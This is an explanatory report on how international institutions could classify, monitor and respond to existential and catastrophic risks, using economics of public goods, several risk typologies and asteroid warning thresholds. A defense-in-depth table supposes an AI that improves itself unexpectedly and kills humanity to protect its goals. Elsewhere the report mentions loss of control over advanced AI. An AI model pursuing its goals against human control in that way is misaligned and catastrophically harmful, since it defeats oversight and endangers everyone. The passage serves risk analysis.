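# Governing existential risk: how international institutions could classify, monitor and respond to catastrophic technological dangers

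## What an existential risk is, and why one country cannot manage it alone

An existential risk is one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which treated such risks as a separate category. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), an Oxford report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, counts not only human extinction but also a disaster that leaves some people alive but unable to rebuild society.

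A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be an example. Some climate models suggest that a regional war with 100 nuclear weapons would darken and cool the planet enough to put two billion people at risk of starvation, though the Global Priorities Project warns that this figure may be too pessimistic. Bostrom does not class such a war as an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

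The distinction between existential and lesser catastrophes rests on whether humanity could recover, and there is little evidence on that. No event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so nobody knows how civilization would cope with one that did. One catastrophe might also set off another, or leave the survivors less able to withstand the next. The Global Priorities Project takes no position on how likely recovery is, so it discusses lesser catastrophes alongside existential ones.

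### The main technological sources

Nature poses some existential risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the historical record suggests that they are very unlikely to end humanity within a century. The larger worry is technology, and four sources come up most often:

- **Nuclear war.** In one model, an exchange of 4,000 weapons between the United States and Russia cools the planet by about 8°C and makes it impossible to grow food for four to five years.
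- **Engineered pathogens.** Natural diseases that kill quickly tend to run out of hosts before they spread far, and a designer might be able to remove that limit.
- **Advanced AI.** People could lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or use such systems to do enormous harm.
- **Climate engineering.** If a thick layer of sunlight-reflecting particles were holding down the planet's temperature and the spraying suddenly stopped for more than a few months, very rapid and damaging warming would follow.

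Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which developers count in operations or chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Compute and weights pose very different problems for a government, because chips are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, house and power, while anyone who copies the weights has the model.

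### Why each country spends too little

A lower risk of extinction is a global public good. It benefits every country, nobody can exclude the countries that did not pay for it, and one country's safety does not reduce another's.

Suppose a government is considering stricter containment rules for its biology laboratories. The rules would cost the country, say, $10 billion and prevent $100 billion in expected damage worldwide, $4 billion of it in that country. The world would gain $90 billion overall, but the country would lose $6 billion, so a government that considers only its own citizens will reject the rules.

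The economist Scott Barrett explains in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that trouble starts when an action's benefit to the world exceeds its cost, but the cost exceeds what any single country would gain. The natural remedy is to share the cost. If a benefit of 100 is spread equally across 25 countries, each gains 4, and each could pay 0.4 towards a total cost of 10 and keep 3.6. But a country that stays out while the other 24 pay keeps the full 4, so all 25 have an incentive to free ride.

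Within a country, the government gets around the problem by taxing people whether they like it or not. No world government exists to do the same. The United Nations cannot tax, and states join treaties only if they choose to. Bostrom concludes that respect for sovereignty is no excuse for leaving a major existential risk alone. Barrett is more doubtful about giving up sovereignty, because peoples want different things, a world government would inevitably favor some over others, and few states show interest in creating one. He thinks international arrangements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay in and comply. That is a demanding standard, but it is hard to see what else could work among states that are free to leave.

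Even a perfect bargain among today's governments would probably do too little, because the 100 in the example covers only people now alive. Most of those who would benefit from humanity's survival are not yet born and have no vote. Governments also change, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes how one administration may negotiate safety standards that the next abandons. The survey treats free riding as a separate problem from racing, in which competitors cut back on safety to avoid falling behind, though a country can do both at once.

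### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

How much damage free riding does depends on how countries' efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that the efforts add up. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) worked out what happens when they don't, and Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the possibilities with a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the combined labor of all the builders, safety depends on total effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, safety depends on the best effort. If attackers will come over at the lowest point, safety depends on the lowest effort, the weakest link.

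Reducing greenhouse gas emissions is a **total effort** problem, because the climate responds to the sum of everyone's emissions. In the 25-country example, each country can now pay 10 for a measure that gives 4 to every country. If all of them act, each receives 100, for a net gain of 90. A country that holds back while the rest act receives 96 and pays nothing. Holding back leaves a country 6 better off whatever the others do, so if every government reasons this way, none acts and none gains. The others could threaten to stop their own efforts if one country holds back, but that would hurt them too, and Barrett argues that the threat becomes less believable as the number of countries grows.

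States can still cooperate against a global danger. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came into force in 1989, and nearly every state has ratified it. The Global Priorities Project presents this as a case of states resisting the temptation to free ride. Barrett's explanation is probably closer to the truth: the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and compensated poorer countries for the cost of complying, so joining was in countries' own interest. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, adds that the chemicals had cheap substitutes, which fossil fuels at the time did not. It will be harder to get states to restrain a technology that has no good substitute.

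In a **best-effort** problem, one success is enough for everyone. The commentary *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in the magazine Resources, describes a hypothetical asteroid that will strike in 25 years and almost certainly end the human species. Deflecting it would be worth the cost to a single large country even if nobody else contributed, so the commentary concludes that the effort would be funded. Anomaly is less sure, since each capable government would still prefer that another one paid. Hirshleifer's analysis gives this doubt some support, because it finds that undersupply tends to be worse when only the best effort counts than when total effort does.

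Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem that needed every country, because the disease could return from any place where it survived. The last naturally occurring case of the endemic disease was in Somalia in 1977. Eradication cost about $100 million more than continued control would have, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

In theory, the weakest link is the easier case. Suppose each of the 25 countries receives 100, but only if all of them pay their 10. Once the other 24 have paid, the last country gains 90 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to free ride. Hirshleifer finds that undersupply is milder here than under total effort, and Varian shows that if the participants are all alike, their separate choices are also best for the group. But *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) found that money for eradication was hard to raise, even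 though the benefits were more than 400 times the cost. Some poor countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and contrary to the theory's prediction, that help did not come easily.

Containing a dangerous technology is usually a weakest-link problem, because one failure anywhere exposes everybody. Barrett describes defense against bioterrorism this way. He expects countries to spend too little on preventing an attack, since none can count on the others to prevent one, and to spend more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Such measures are much less useful against a danger that might leave no survivors.

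The comparison with smallpox can also make cooperation look easier than it would be for a dangerous technology. No country profited from having smallpox circulate among its own people, whereas a government may badly want the technology that others are asking it to give up. In the example, a country that expected to gain more than 90 by going ahead would do so, and the other 24 would each have spent 10 for nothing. Varian finds that when participants differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. Even if 100 countries each had an independent 99 percent chance of keeping a pathogen contained, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 37 percent.

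The number of actors able to cause the disaster therefore matters a great deal. For frontier AI, that number is still small. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) stresses that the leading developers and a few states hold disproportionate leverage, and warns that talk of shared responsibility should not excuse them. Anything that spreads the capability, such as cheaper compute or stolen model weights, increases the number. In biotechnology, the capability has been spreading for years as costs fall and good laboratories become more common.

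Most real dangers mix the three kinds. Inventing a method that keeps AI systems under control would be a best-effort good, because one laboratory could find it and everyone could use it. Getting every developer to apply the method would be a weakest-link good. Rivals give up much less by sharing a method than by accepting a limit, which helps to explain why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that even competitors gain from sharing certain safety research. With climate engineering, restraint is a weakest-link problem, because one country could start spraying against the wishes of the rest. But if the spraying ever stopped, any one country able to resume it in time could prevent the sudden warming that would follow, so the world would be safer in that case if more countries had the capability.

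### Why experience teaches so little

Societies learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and reactor failures by going through many of them and changing their habits afterwards. Bostrom argues that this method cannot work for existential risks because humanity could not recover from the first failure, so precautions have to be in place before one ever happens.

A long period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one, so that record cannot rule out a risk of that size. Over the next hundred years, the same annual risk would amount to a 63 percent chance of war.

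Estimates of existential risk have to rest on indirect evidence, such as physical models, near misses and smaller events of the same kind. Small asteroid impacts help to show how often large ones occur, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence. Estimates made under these conditions will sometimes be badly wrong. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know to be impossible. Bostrom still counts this as an existential risk, because the people deciding could rely only on what was known at the time. His view implies that a careful institution will sometimes spend heavily to guard against a danger that turns out not to have existed.

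Psychological biases make the problem worse. In a 1992 study that the Global Priorities Project cites, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the answers were $80, $78 and $88. People also judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. In *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) counted 97 mentions of existential risks in United Nations documents, and 67 of them were about nuclear war. This may be partly because people can easily recall Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

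### Classifying, monitoring and responding

International institutions could classify, monitor and respond to these dangers. Classifying means deciding whether a danger is existential or catastrophic, and how grave it is, before anyone has seen it happen. Monitoring means gathering evidence, for example by tracking asteroids, inspecting nuclear plants or testing frontier models. It also helps in a weakest-link problem, because a country will restrain itself more readily if it can see that the others are doing the same. Responding covers any action that follows, from a public warning to a joint defense or a ban.

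An institution may do one of these tasks well and leave the others undone. For example, a panel of scientists can describe a danger accurately while no government has a duty to act on the description. If the tasks are connected at all, they are connected by a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance (a number, a finding or a vote) that obliges or permits an institution to act.

The same questions therefore apply to an asteroid warning network and to a treaty on AI. Who decides that the danger requires action, and can a powerful state block that decision? What evidence do they use, and can the country under suspicion withhold it? Which responses are then mandatory, and which depend on enough governments being willing at the time?

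## Proposals for classifying existential risks

Before an institution can act on a trigger, someone has to define which dangers the trigger covers. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen ways of classifying these dangers. The schemes overlap considerably, and they differ mainly because researchers designed them to answer different practical questions, such as which danger to tackle first, which powers governments lack or how to divide a budget.

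### Bostrom's grid

The oldest of these schemes sorts risks by how bad the outcome would be. In 2002 Bostrom classified them by scope, meaning how many people would be affected (personal, local or global), and intensity, meaning how badly each would suffer (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. His third dimension is probability. Other things being equal, he treats a risk as more serious if it is likely and if human action can greatly change its likelihood.

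Bostrom (2013) revised his grid to extend scope across time, so that an existential risk is one that would be "crushing" for practically all later generations. He also revised his list of ways humanity could lose its future. The 2002 list had bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (people survive but never develop further), shrieks (an advanced civilization emerges in a narrow and mostly undesirable form) and whimpers (the things people value slowly disappear). The 2013 list is based on "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity might die out before reaching it, stagnate or collapse and never reach it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then ruin itself.

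The grid is useful for deciding which dangers deserve attention first. Bostrom argues that on many theories of value, even a small cut in existential risk is worth an enormous amount because so many future lives are at stake. But the grid puts an asteroid and a hostile superintelligence in the same box, although they call for completely different precautions. For this reason, Sundaram and Mani (2025) prefer schemes that deal with causes and processes in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council.

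Separating global catastrophes from ordinary disasters also requires a numerical threshold, and the proposals differ widely. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. The Global Challenges Foundation suggested the deaths of a tenth of the world's population in 2016, and Luke Kemp and colleagues suggested a quarter in 2022, along with severe disruption of systems such as food. With about 8 billion people alive, these thresholds range from 10 million to 2 billion deaths. COVID-19 killed 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million in all, so it might meet the lowest threshold, but it falls far short of the others. The 1918 influenza also falls well short of the higher thresholds, even on the highest estimate of its toll, 5.4 percent of humanity.

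Mixing up the levels can produce large errors. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a volcano causing an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000. Sundaram and Mani cite a figure of 1 in 6 as a sign that Ord badly underestimated the danger. However, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) gives 1 in 6 as the chance per century of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more. Humanity survived an eruption on that scale at Tambora in 1815, so both figures could be right.

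### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom sorts technologies by how they might bring down civilization. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were gray because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to build one, Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed, whatever governments did.

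Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no mechanism reliably solves the worst disputes between states, and human motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

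He describes four types of vulnerability, each with an imaginary example.

- **Easy nukes (Type-1).** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. What matters is the combination of ease and damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.
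- **Safe first strike (Type-2a).** Only a few powerful actors have the weapon, but they have strong reasons to use it. During the Cold War, neither superpower could count on destroying the other's missile submarines. A technology that made submarines easy to track could have rewarded whoever attacked first.
- **Worse global warming (Type-2b).** Nobody can cause the disaster alone, but a great many people each gain by adding a little to it. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions would cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of 3°C.
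- **Surprising strangelets (Type-0).** A technology carries a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium would not contribute.

Bostrom reserves the "strangelets" type for disasters that are only bad luck. If governments knew of a 1 percent chance of disaster and went ahead for fear that a rival would get there first, he would classify the danger under the "safe first strike" type, because better coordination could have prevented it. A race to build superintelligence despite known risks would also fit that type.

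The typology is meant to show which powers governments lack. Bostrom considers several other remedies insufficient. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would achieve surprisingly little against easy mass destruction. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a technology to cause mass destruction, would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If that number is equally likely to fall in any of four bands, each ten times as wide as the one before, halving the number of potential attackers covers only about a third of one band and so would prevent the disaster in roughly 8 percent of cases.

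The first remaining power is policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack, which states would need if mass destruction became easy. The second is an authority that could make states cooperate even where their vital interests were at stake, which the world would need if a state could safely strike first or if global warming were worse. A deadly pathogen that was cheap to make might require both, because one state's failure to police it could endanger all the others.

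Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far the policing might have to go. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and human officers look into anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output. He also argues that governments might have to build it before they knew of a specific threat, since someone could publish a dangerous recipe and leave them only days or hours to react.

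Bostrom does not recommend this, and he lists many of the dangers himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. Permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe on his 2013 list, so the remedy itself carries an existential risk. The case for the remedy depends on which risk is larger, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

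Others are more hostile. In an early reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance system, and that people with different moral views have not had a chance to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The typology is still useful to someone who rejects the Panopticon, because it explains why better police cannot prevent a nuclear first strike and why a treaty between governments may do nothing about a lone attacker.

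### Critical systems, spread and failure

The Cambridge scheme starts from the things that keep people alive. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), break every scenario into three parts:

1. A **critical system** fails. These range from the physical environment and the human body up to food supply and health care.
2. The failure **spreads** around the world, through natural processes such as air currents, through human networks such as air travel, or through something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm.
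3. People **fail to prevent or limit** it. The mistakes might be those of individuals, of institutions or of the international system.

For a large asteroid, the critical system is food production, dust in the atmosphere spreads the damage, and the failure is having no way to deflect the asteroid.

When Avin and colleagues sorted eight scenarios in this way, they found that asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all starve people by blocking sunlight. Together, these dangers might justify the cost of developing food that grows without sunlight, even though a government that considers them one at a time might think that none of them does. The scheme is most useful for finding measures like this, which protect against several dangers. It can also help a government work out which experts to call when a new danger appears.

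But a measure that helps against three dangers is not always better than one that helps against a single, more likely danger. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that probability, effectiveness and cost also matter, but their scheme does not provide them. They also left the third part of the scheme, human failures, out of their tables because it would have split each scenario into too many variants. A pandemic that starts because nobody paid for animal disease surveillance, for instance, is a different policy problem from one that starts with a laboratory leak. The omission makes the tables less useful for designing an institution, because human failures are what an institution can most easily correct. At Fukushima, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

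### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster agencies have long separated a hazard from the conditions that make it deadly. An earthquake is a hazard, the people living near the fault are exposed to it, and their badly built houses make them vulnerable. In 2018 Liu, Lauta and Maas applied this approach to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. Sundaram and Mani explain that the paper started from the standard formula, risk equals hazard multiplied by vulnerability, and added that either factor could be large enough to make the result existential. An ordinary shock might therefore ruin a sufficiently fragile civilization.

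In 2021, for example, Lara Mani and colleagues identified places where moderate volcanic eruptions could do worldwide damage because shipping lanes, undersea cables and other important systems are concentrated nearby. Governments cannot prevent the eruptions, but they could reroute the cables. The scheme therefore helps institutions decide whether to work on the source of a danger or on society's weaknesses. But almost anything can count as a vulnerability, including inequality, distrust and poor government, so it is hard to say where an institution's responsibilities end.

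The same approach shaped the UN's work. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, had compiled a catalog of 302 hazards, from floods to food contamination. Stauffer and colleagues, who wrote their briefing note for UNDRR, wanted to know which of them could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They drew on 254 responses to a survey of experts and picked the 10 hazards on which the experts agreed most:

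- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation agents
- infrastructure disruption
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

The list oddly includes algal blooms but not asteroids, even though the catalog covered near-Earth objects, probably because the survey measured agreement and not severity. Armed conflict scored 100 percent because all 26 people who answered that question said it could escalate, while the experts split 38 to 39 on flash floods. The survey asked about hazards already in the catalog, which left out AI and climate change. Respondents brought up both, and Stauffer and colleagues added them as drivers that can create or worsen other hazards.

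The more useful part of the briefing note is a list of ten traits that such hazards tend to share, each with a matching weakness in government. Some hazards grow exponentially, for instance, while governments prepare too late. Others come from technologies that develop faster than the rules governing them. In 2011 two research groups made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible among mammals, and the argument over how to regulate such work began only afterwards. An agency that prepared for these traits would have some protection against hazards nobody has thought of yet.

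The revised edition of UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) catalogs 281 hazards in eight types and adds sections on monitoring and on how hazards combine. Governments use it to assess risks and prepare for disasters, but listing a hazard does not oblige anyone to act.

### Defense in depth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), classify a danger by how it gets past three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. Each danger belongs to one class per layer, as in these four examples from their paper:

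| Scenario | How it starts | How it grows | How it reaches everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious: a small group intends harm | Cascading: it spreads in many steps | Vector: people carry it with them |
| An asteroid causes a long winter | Natural | Large: the damage is global at once | Habitat: crops no longer grow |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, which causes a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage: a few decisions do vast damage | Habitat |
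| An AI improves itself unexpectedly and kills humanity to protect its goals | Unseen: nobody foresaw the harm | Leverage | Agency: it deliberately hunts down survivors |

The chance of extinction is then

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone.

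Suppose, using invented numbers, that for an engineered pandemic over the next century, c is 20 percent, g is 25 percent and e is 2 percent. The chance of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any of the three factors halves the total, but removing one percentage point has more effect on a smaller factor. Cutting c from 20 to 19 percent lowers the total by a twentieth, while cutting e from 2 to 1 percent lowers it by half. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise governments to look for the factor they can halve the most times with the money available.

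Each further halving of the same factor is usually harder. Suppose the first halving in any layer costs $1 billion and the second costs $2 billion. A government with $3 billion could halve one factor twice, reducing the risk to 1 in 4,000, or halve all three factors once, reducing it to 1 in 8,000. With $1 billion, it could afford only one halving. The advice to strengthen every layer therefore applies mainly to large budgets. Huge asteroids are an exception because there is little hope of keeping the damage local after an impact, so the money should go to deflection beforehand and food supplies afterwards.

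The formula is true by definition, but its inputs are hard to estimate. No global catastrophe has ever killed everyone, so e could easily be ten times higher or lower than 2 percent, which would put the total anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Some of this uncertainty doesn't affect the advice, because a government only has to judge whether a measure would halve e, whatever e is. That can also be hard to judge. Underground refuges, for example, might save the species, or they might add little to the protection that submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide.

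Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that their calculation leaves out interactions. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defenses against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to a second, where congestion forced them to taxi on the runway, and two collided. The scheme covers only extinction, so it does not classify other existential risks, such as a permanent dictatorship.

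### Categories for AI

The European Union's categories cover only AI and carry legal duties. Its AI Act (2024) defines "systemic risk" as a danger that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU's market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four specific risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

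These categories do not grade outcomes by severity. Loss of control, for example, could include both a brief incident at one company and the end of humanity. "Systemic" also has a different meaning here than in disaster research, where it describes failures that cascade through connected systems.

Asteroids have the Torino scale, nuclear accidents have an event scale and the World Health Organization has emergency levels. For AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed graded terms in 2024: "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster". A disaster disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. The top grade could therefore cover both a long blackout in one city and the loss of control over a superintelligence. A scale meant to trigger an international response would need several more grades above "disaster".

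### One pandemic, three institutions

The choice of classification scheme affects who is responsible. For example, a technician at a private laboratory might engineer a virus with a long incubation period and deliberately release it at a busy airport. The virus could spread to every continent before doctors noticed it, and kill billions of people.

This is the easy-nukes type in Bostrom's typology, since one person with very unusual motives had the means to devastate civilization. The responsible institutions are the police and intelligence services, and an international authority that can compel every state to have good ones. The closest existing authority is the UN Security Council, whose Resolution 1540 (2004) already requires states to keep biological weapons out of the hands of private groups.

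Avin and colleagues would break the same event into three parts. The virus attacked the human body and overwhelmed health care, it spread by copying itself and traveling by air, and several safeguards failed. The laboratory may have screened its staff badly or had poor incentives to report problems, and it may have had no outside oversight. A laboratory regulator could have corrected most of these failures, ideally with an international body checking that regulators everywhere did their work.

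Defense in depth classifies the release as malicious, cascading and spread by a vector. The outbreak grows in many steps, so there are many chances to interrupt it, and an early response achieves far more than a late one. The money should go to public health agencies and the WHO if faster detection is the cheapest way to halve one of the three factors, or to civil defense if refuges are cheaper.

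| Scheme | What went wrong | Who should have acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable world | One person had the means and the motive | Police, with an authority over states |
| Systems, spread and failure | The laboratory's safeguards failed | Laboratory regulators |
| Defense in depth | Nobody stopped the outbreak while it was small | Public health agencies and the WHO |

A sensible government would want all three answers, but each agency could reasonably regard the problem as someone else's. Existing law divides responsibility by cause. Sundaram and Mani note that the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, covers even a small attack with a biological weapon but not a much worse natural outbreak. In the first days of a pandemic, officials may not know whether they face an attack, an accident or a natural disease. A trigger that depended on the cause could stay unused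 while they tried to find out, so a trigger based on the speed of spread and the death rate would be safer.

### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field presents value judgments as neutral analysis. They mainly criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that people should use technology to become something more than human, that the best future contains the largest total of well-being, and that effects on the distant future often matter more than effects on people alive now. They think few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

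The beliefs behind a classification affect what counts as a disaster. On Bostrom's 2013 list, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but never advanced much technologically would be an existential catastrophe, in the same broad category as extinction by nuclear war. Most people would probably find that strange.

Cremer and Kemp argue that vaguer definitions do not solve the problem. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, and proposes making humanity safe first and working out what that potential is later. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten an undefined potential. They also consider the line between catastrophic and existential risks arbitrary, since no one understands societies well enough to know which disasters would change the course of history. They argue that "Is climate change an existential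 risk?" is the wrong question, because climate change might contribute to a collapse through wars and failed harvests without killing everyone directly.

Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody wants human extinction, whatever their theory of value, so a scheme confined to extinction avoids most of the controversy. Defense in depth is such a scheme. Cremer and Kemp also grant that Bostrom's 2013 definition states its values openly, which makes it easier to reject. The charge is weaker against schemes that trace how disasters happen, because a person can agree with Avin and colleagues that dust from an asteroid would ruin harvests without having any opinion about posthumans.

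A threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. The UN's briefing note adopts the 10 percent figure for global catastrophes while calling it arbitrary, and laws on voting ages and speed limits work well enough with arbitrary numbers. Who chooses the number matters more. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics, and they want a much wider public to decide which risks are worth taking. That would be slow, and a global public might still disagree, but the judgments would be made openly.

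The disagreement has practical consequences for AI. If a permanent government ban on superintelligence kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, the ban would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2013 definition. The UN briefing note counts only extinction or the irreversible collapse of society, so under its definition the same ban would be a precaution.

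## Asteroids and epidemics: two alarm systems already in force

Two international systems, one for asteroids and one for disease outbreaks, already link a classification of danger to a planned response. Each has faced a serious test since 2020, and the asteroid system did much better.

### How astronomers rate an asteroid

The Torino scale rates possible impacts from 0 to 10. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999, mainly to help astronomers explain risks to the public. The rating depends on the chance that an object will hit the Earth and on the energy it would release, which grows with its size and speed. According to the Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, an asteroid the size of a basketball court could explode with the force of a 1-megaton nuclear bomb, and one a kilometer wide would release tens of thousands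 of times more energy.

NASA publishes the official wording of the levels, which comes to roughly this:

| Level | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1–2 | A collision is very unlikely, and the public has no reason for concern |
| 3–4 | At least a 1 percent chance of local destruction (3) or regional devastation (4) |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat to a region (5) or to the whole world (6 and 7) |
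| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

The top three levels describe certain collisions and differ only in how much they would destroy. Level 10 is a collision that would cause a climatic catastrophe that might threaten civilization. Such collisions happen once in 100,000 years or less often. The graded terms proposed for AI incidents do not separate the worst incidents by how much they would destroy.

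The rating does not reflect the time left before impact, so a space agency cannot use it to decide when to start planning a mission. The institutions that have to act use separate thresholds.

### Who acts, and at what risk

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) finds and tracks asteroids and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to recommend how to respond in space to a threatening one. The UN's committee on outer space endorsed plans for both in 2013. In February of that year, an asteroid about 18 meters wide had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people.

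Neither body is large or powerful. *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) reports that IAWN, which NASA coordinates, had 61 signatories from 28 countries, including independent astronomers as well as national institutions. SMPAG, which can recommend a mission but not order one, had 19 members at the time, and the American, Chinese, Japanese and Pakistani space agencies all took part in that meeting.

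The two bodies agreed in 2017 on when each step should begin. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets these minimums:

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Governments prepare on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

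Each number has a stated reason. The 1 percent figure is a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late. Preparations on the ground start at 10 percent because by then astronomers can narrow down where the asteroid might land. The 20-meter limit is low because the damage at Chelyabinsk was a surprise. Mission planning starts up to 50 years ahead so that a spacecraft can study the asteroid before anyone tries to move it.

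Astronomers usually see only a point of light at first, so each size limit also has a brightness equivalent. A dark asteroid looks smaller than it is. The limit for mission planning therefore assumes a very dark surface, which makes it less likely that a dangerous object will be wrongly judged too small to meet the limit.

### The case of 2024 YR4

On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. NASA, the European Space Agency and a group in Italy each run a center that calculates orbits independently. All three centers found a chance of about 0.05 percent that the asteroid would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032.

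An asteroid's estimated impact probability usually falls quickly as more observations come in. For 2024 YR4, it kept rising for over seven weeks, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA that drew on 36 interviews and about 900 emails. The news report *NASA massively lowers impact risk of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* gives the figures for February 19 and 20.

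| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
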